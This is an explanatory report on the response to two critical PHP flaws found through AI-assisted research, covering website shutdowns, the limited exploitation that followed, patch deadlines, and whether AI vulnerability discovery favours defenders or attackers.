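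Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Japanese banks and airlines suspended services, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, shut down supporting services until it could patch them safely, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026).

The mass attack that many people feared had not happened by 26 October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that a researcher recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers, but had set up those servers in a way that made the attack easier. The security company Palo Alto Networks linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws, then withdrew the claim because it could not confirm how the intruder got in.

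A few more successes emerged later that week. Greig (2026) reported in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that the security company GreyNoise had seen at least six. Dream, which had investigated the attack on Taiwan, said an intruder it believed to be Chinese had compromised 24 firewalls, mostly on 23 and 24 October. The intruder concentrated on two that appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Dream did not name the organisation, and CISA declined to comment.

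If Dream is right, a skilled intruder had a tailored attack working within two or three days of the patch. Federal agencies had until 29 October to install it, because CISA added the flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities only that week. CISA had urged everyone to patch on the first day, but a deadline that depends on known exploitation can be set after the first victims have lost data.

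In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the security industry overreacted. Fast patching and closures probably helped prevent a disaster, but they can't be the main reason there were so few victims, because attackers still had plenty of targets that no emergency response could have repaired. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000 used versions too old to receive the patch.

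The difficulty of the attack explains more. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of Germany's cyber security agency, said officials had expected attackers to move much faster. Most versions of the attack that circulated in the first days worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. Closing websites on 21 October was still reasonable, because nobody could be sure of that at the time. But the episode is only weak evidence that defenders would stay ahead of attackers if a similar flaw were easier to exploit.

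### Which side gains more

Defenders have some advantages. They can read the code of their own services, while an outsider may see only the web pages. They can look for vulnerabilities before a service goes online, and one repair by a supplier can protect every customer that installs it. In May 2026 Palo Alto Networks said AI models had found about seven times as many vulnerabilities in its products as it usually discloses in a month, according to Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026). The company said attackers were not exploiting any of them at the time.

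Defenders have to do more than intruders with each fault they find. An intruder needs one fault that works, whereas a public body has to confirm each fault, write or wait for a repair, test it, get approval and install it everywhere. Suppose a team receives ten faults a month and can repair 12. If AI raises the number received to 70, the backlog grows by 58 a month and reaches 348 after six months. The early numbers may be unusually high, because a first search finds errors that have built up over many years. Even so, the team needs more capacity to repair faults as well as a better way to find them.

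Attackers can also respond quickly to a new patch. *Ninety minutes from patch to attack*, from the University of Texas RSOC, reports that attacks began 90 minutes after WordPress fixed a serious flaw in July 2026. Many departments and research groups run websites that are on no central list, the university's security centre warned, and nobody can patch those sites that quickly.

That case was extreme. The research company VulnCheck found that the average time between a vulnerability's publication and its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, CyberScoop reports. The 80-day average is longer than the 43-day median for repairs, but many attacks could still come within hours. Better tools on both sides may have shortened the average, so the fall doesn't show how much AI contributed.

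Whether AI helps defenders or intruders more probably depends on the type of fault. Defenders have most to gain in software that a public body wrote for itself and keeps private, because they have the code and can change it without waiting for a supplier. When a government publishes its code, both sides can search it, so the advantage goes to whoever looks first. Intruders gain most from faults in widely used software after a patch comes out, especially at bodies that take weeks to install it. Finding more faults does little to help the owner of a system that is too old to patch.
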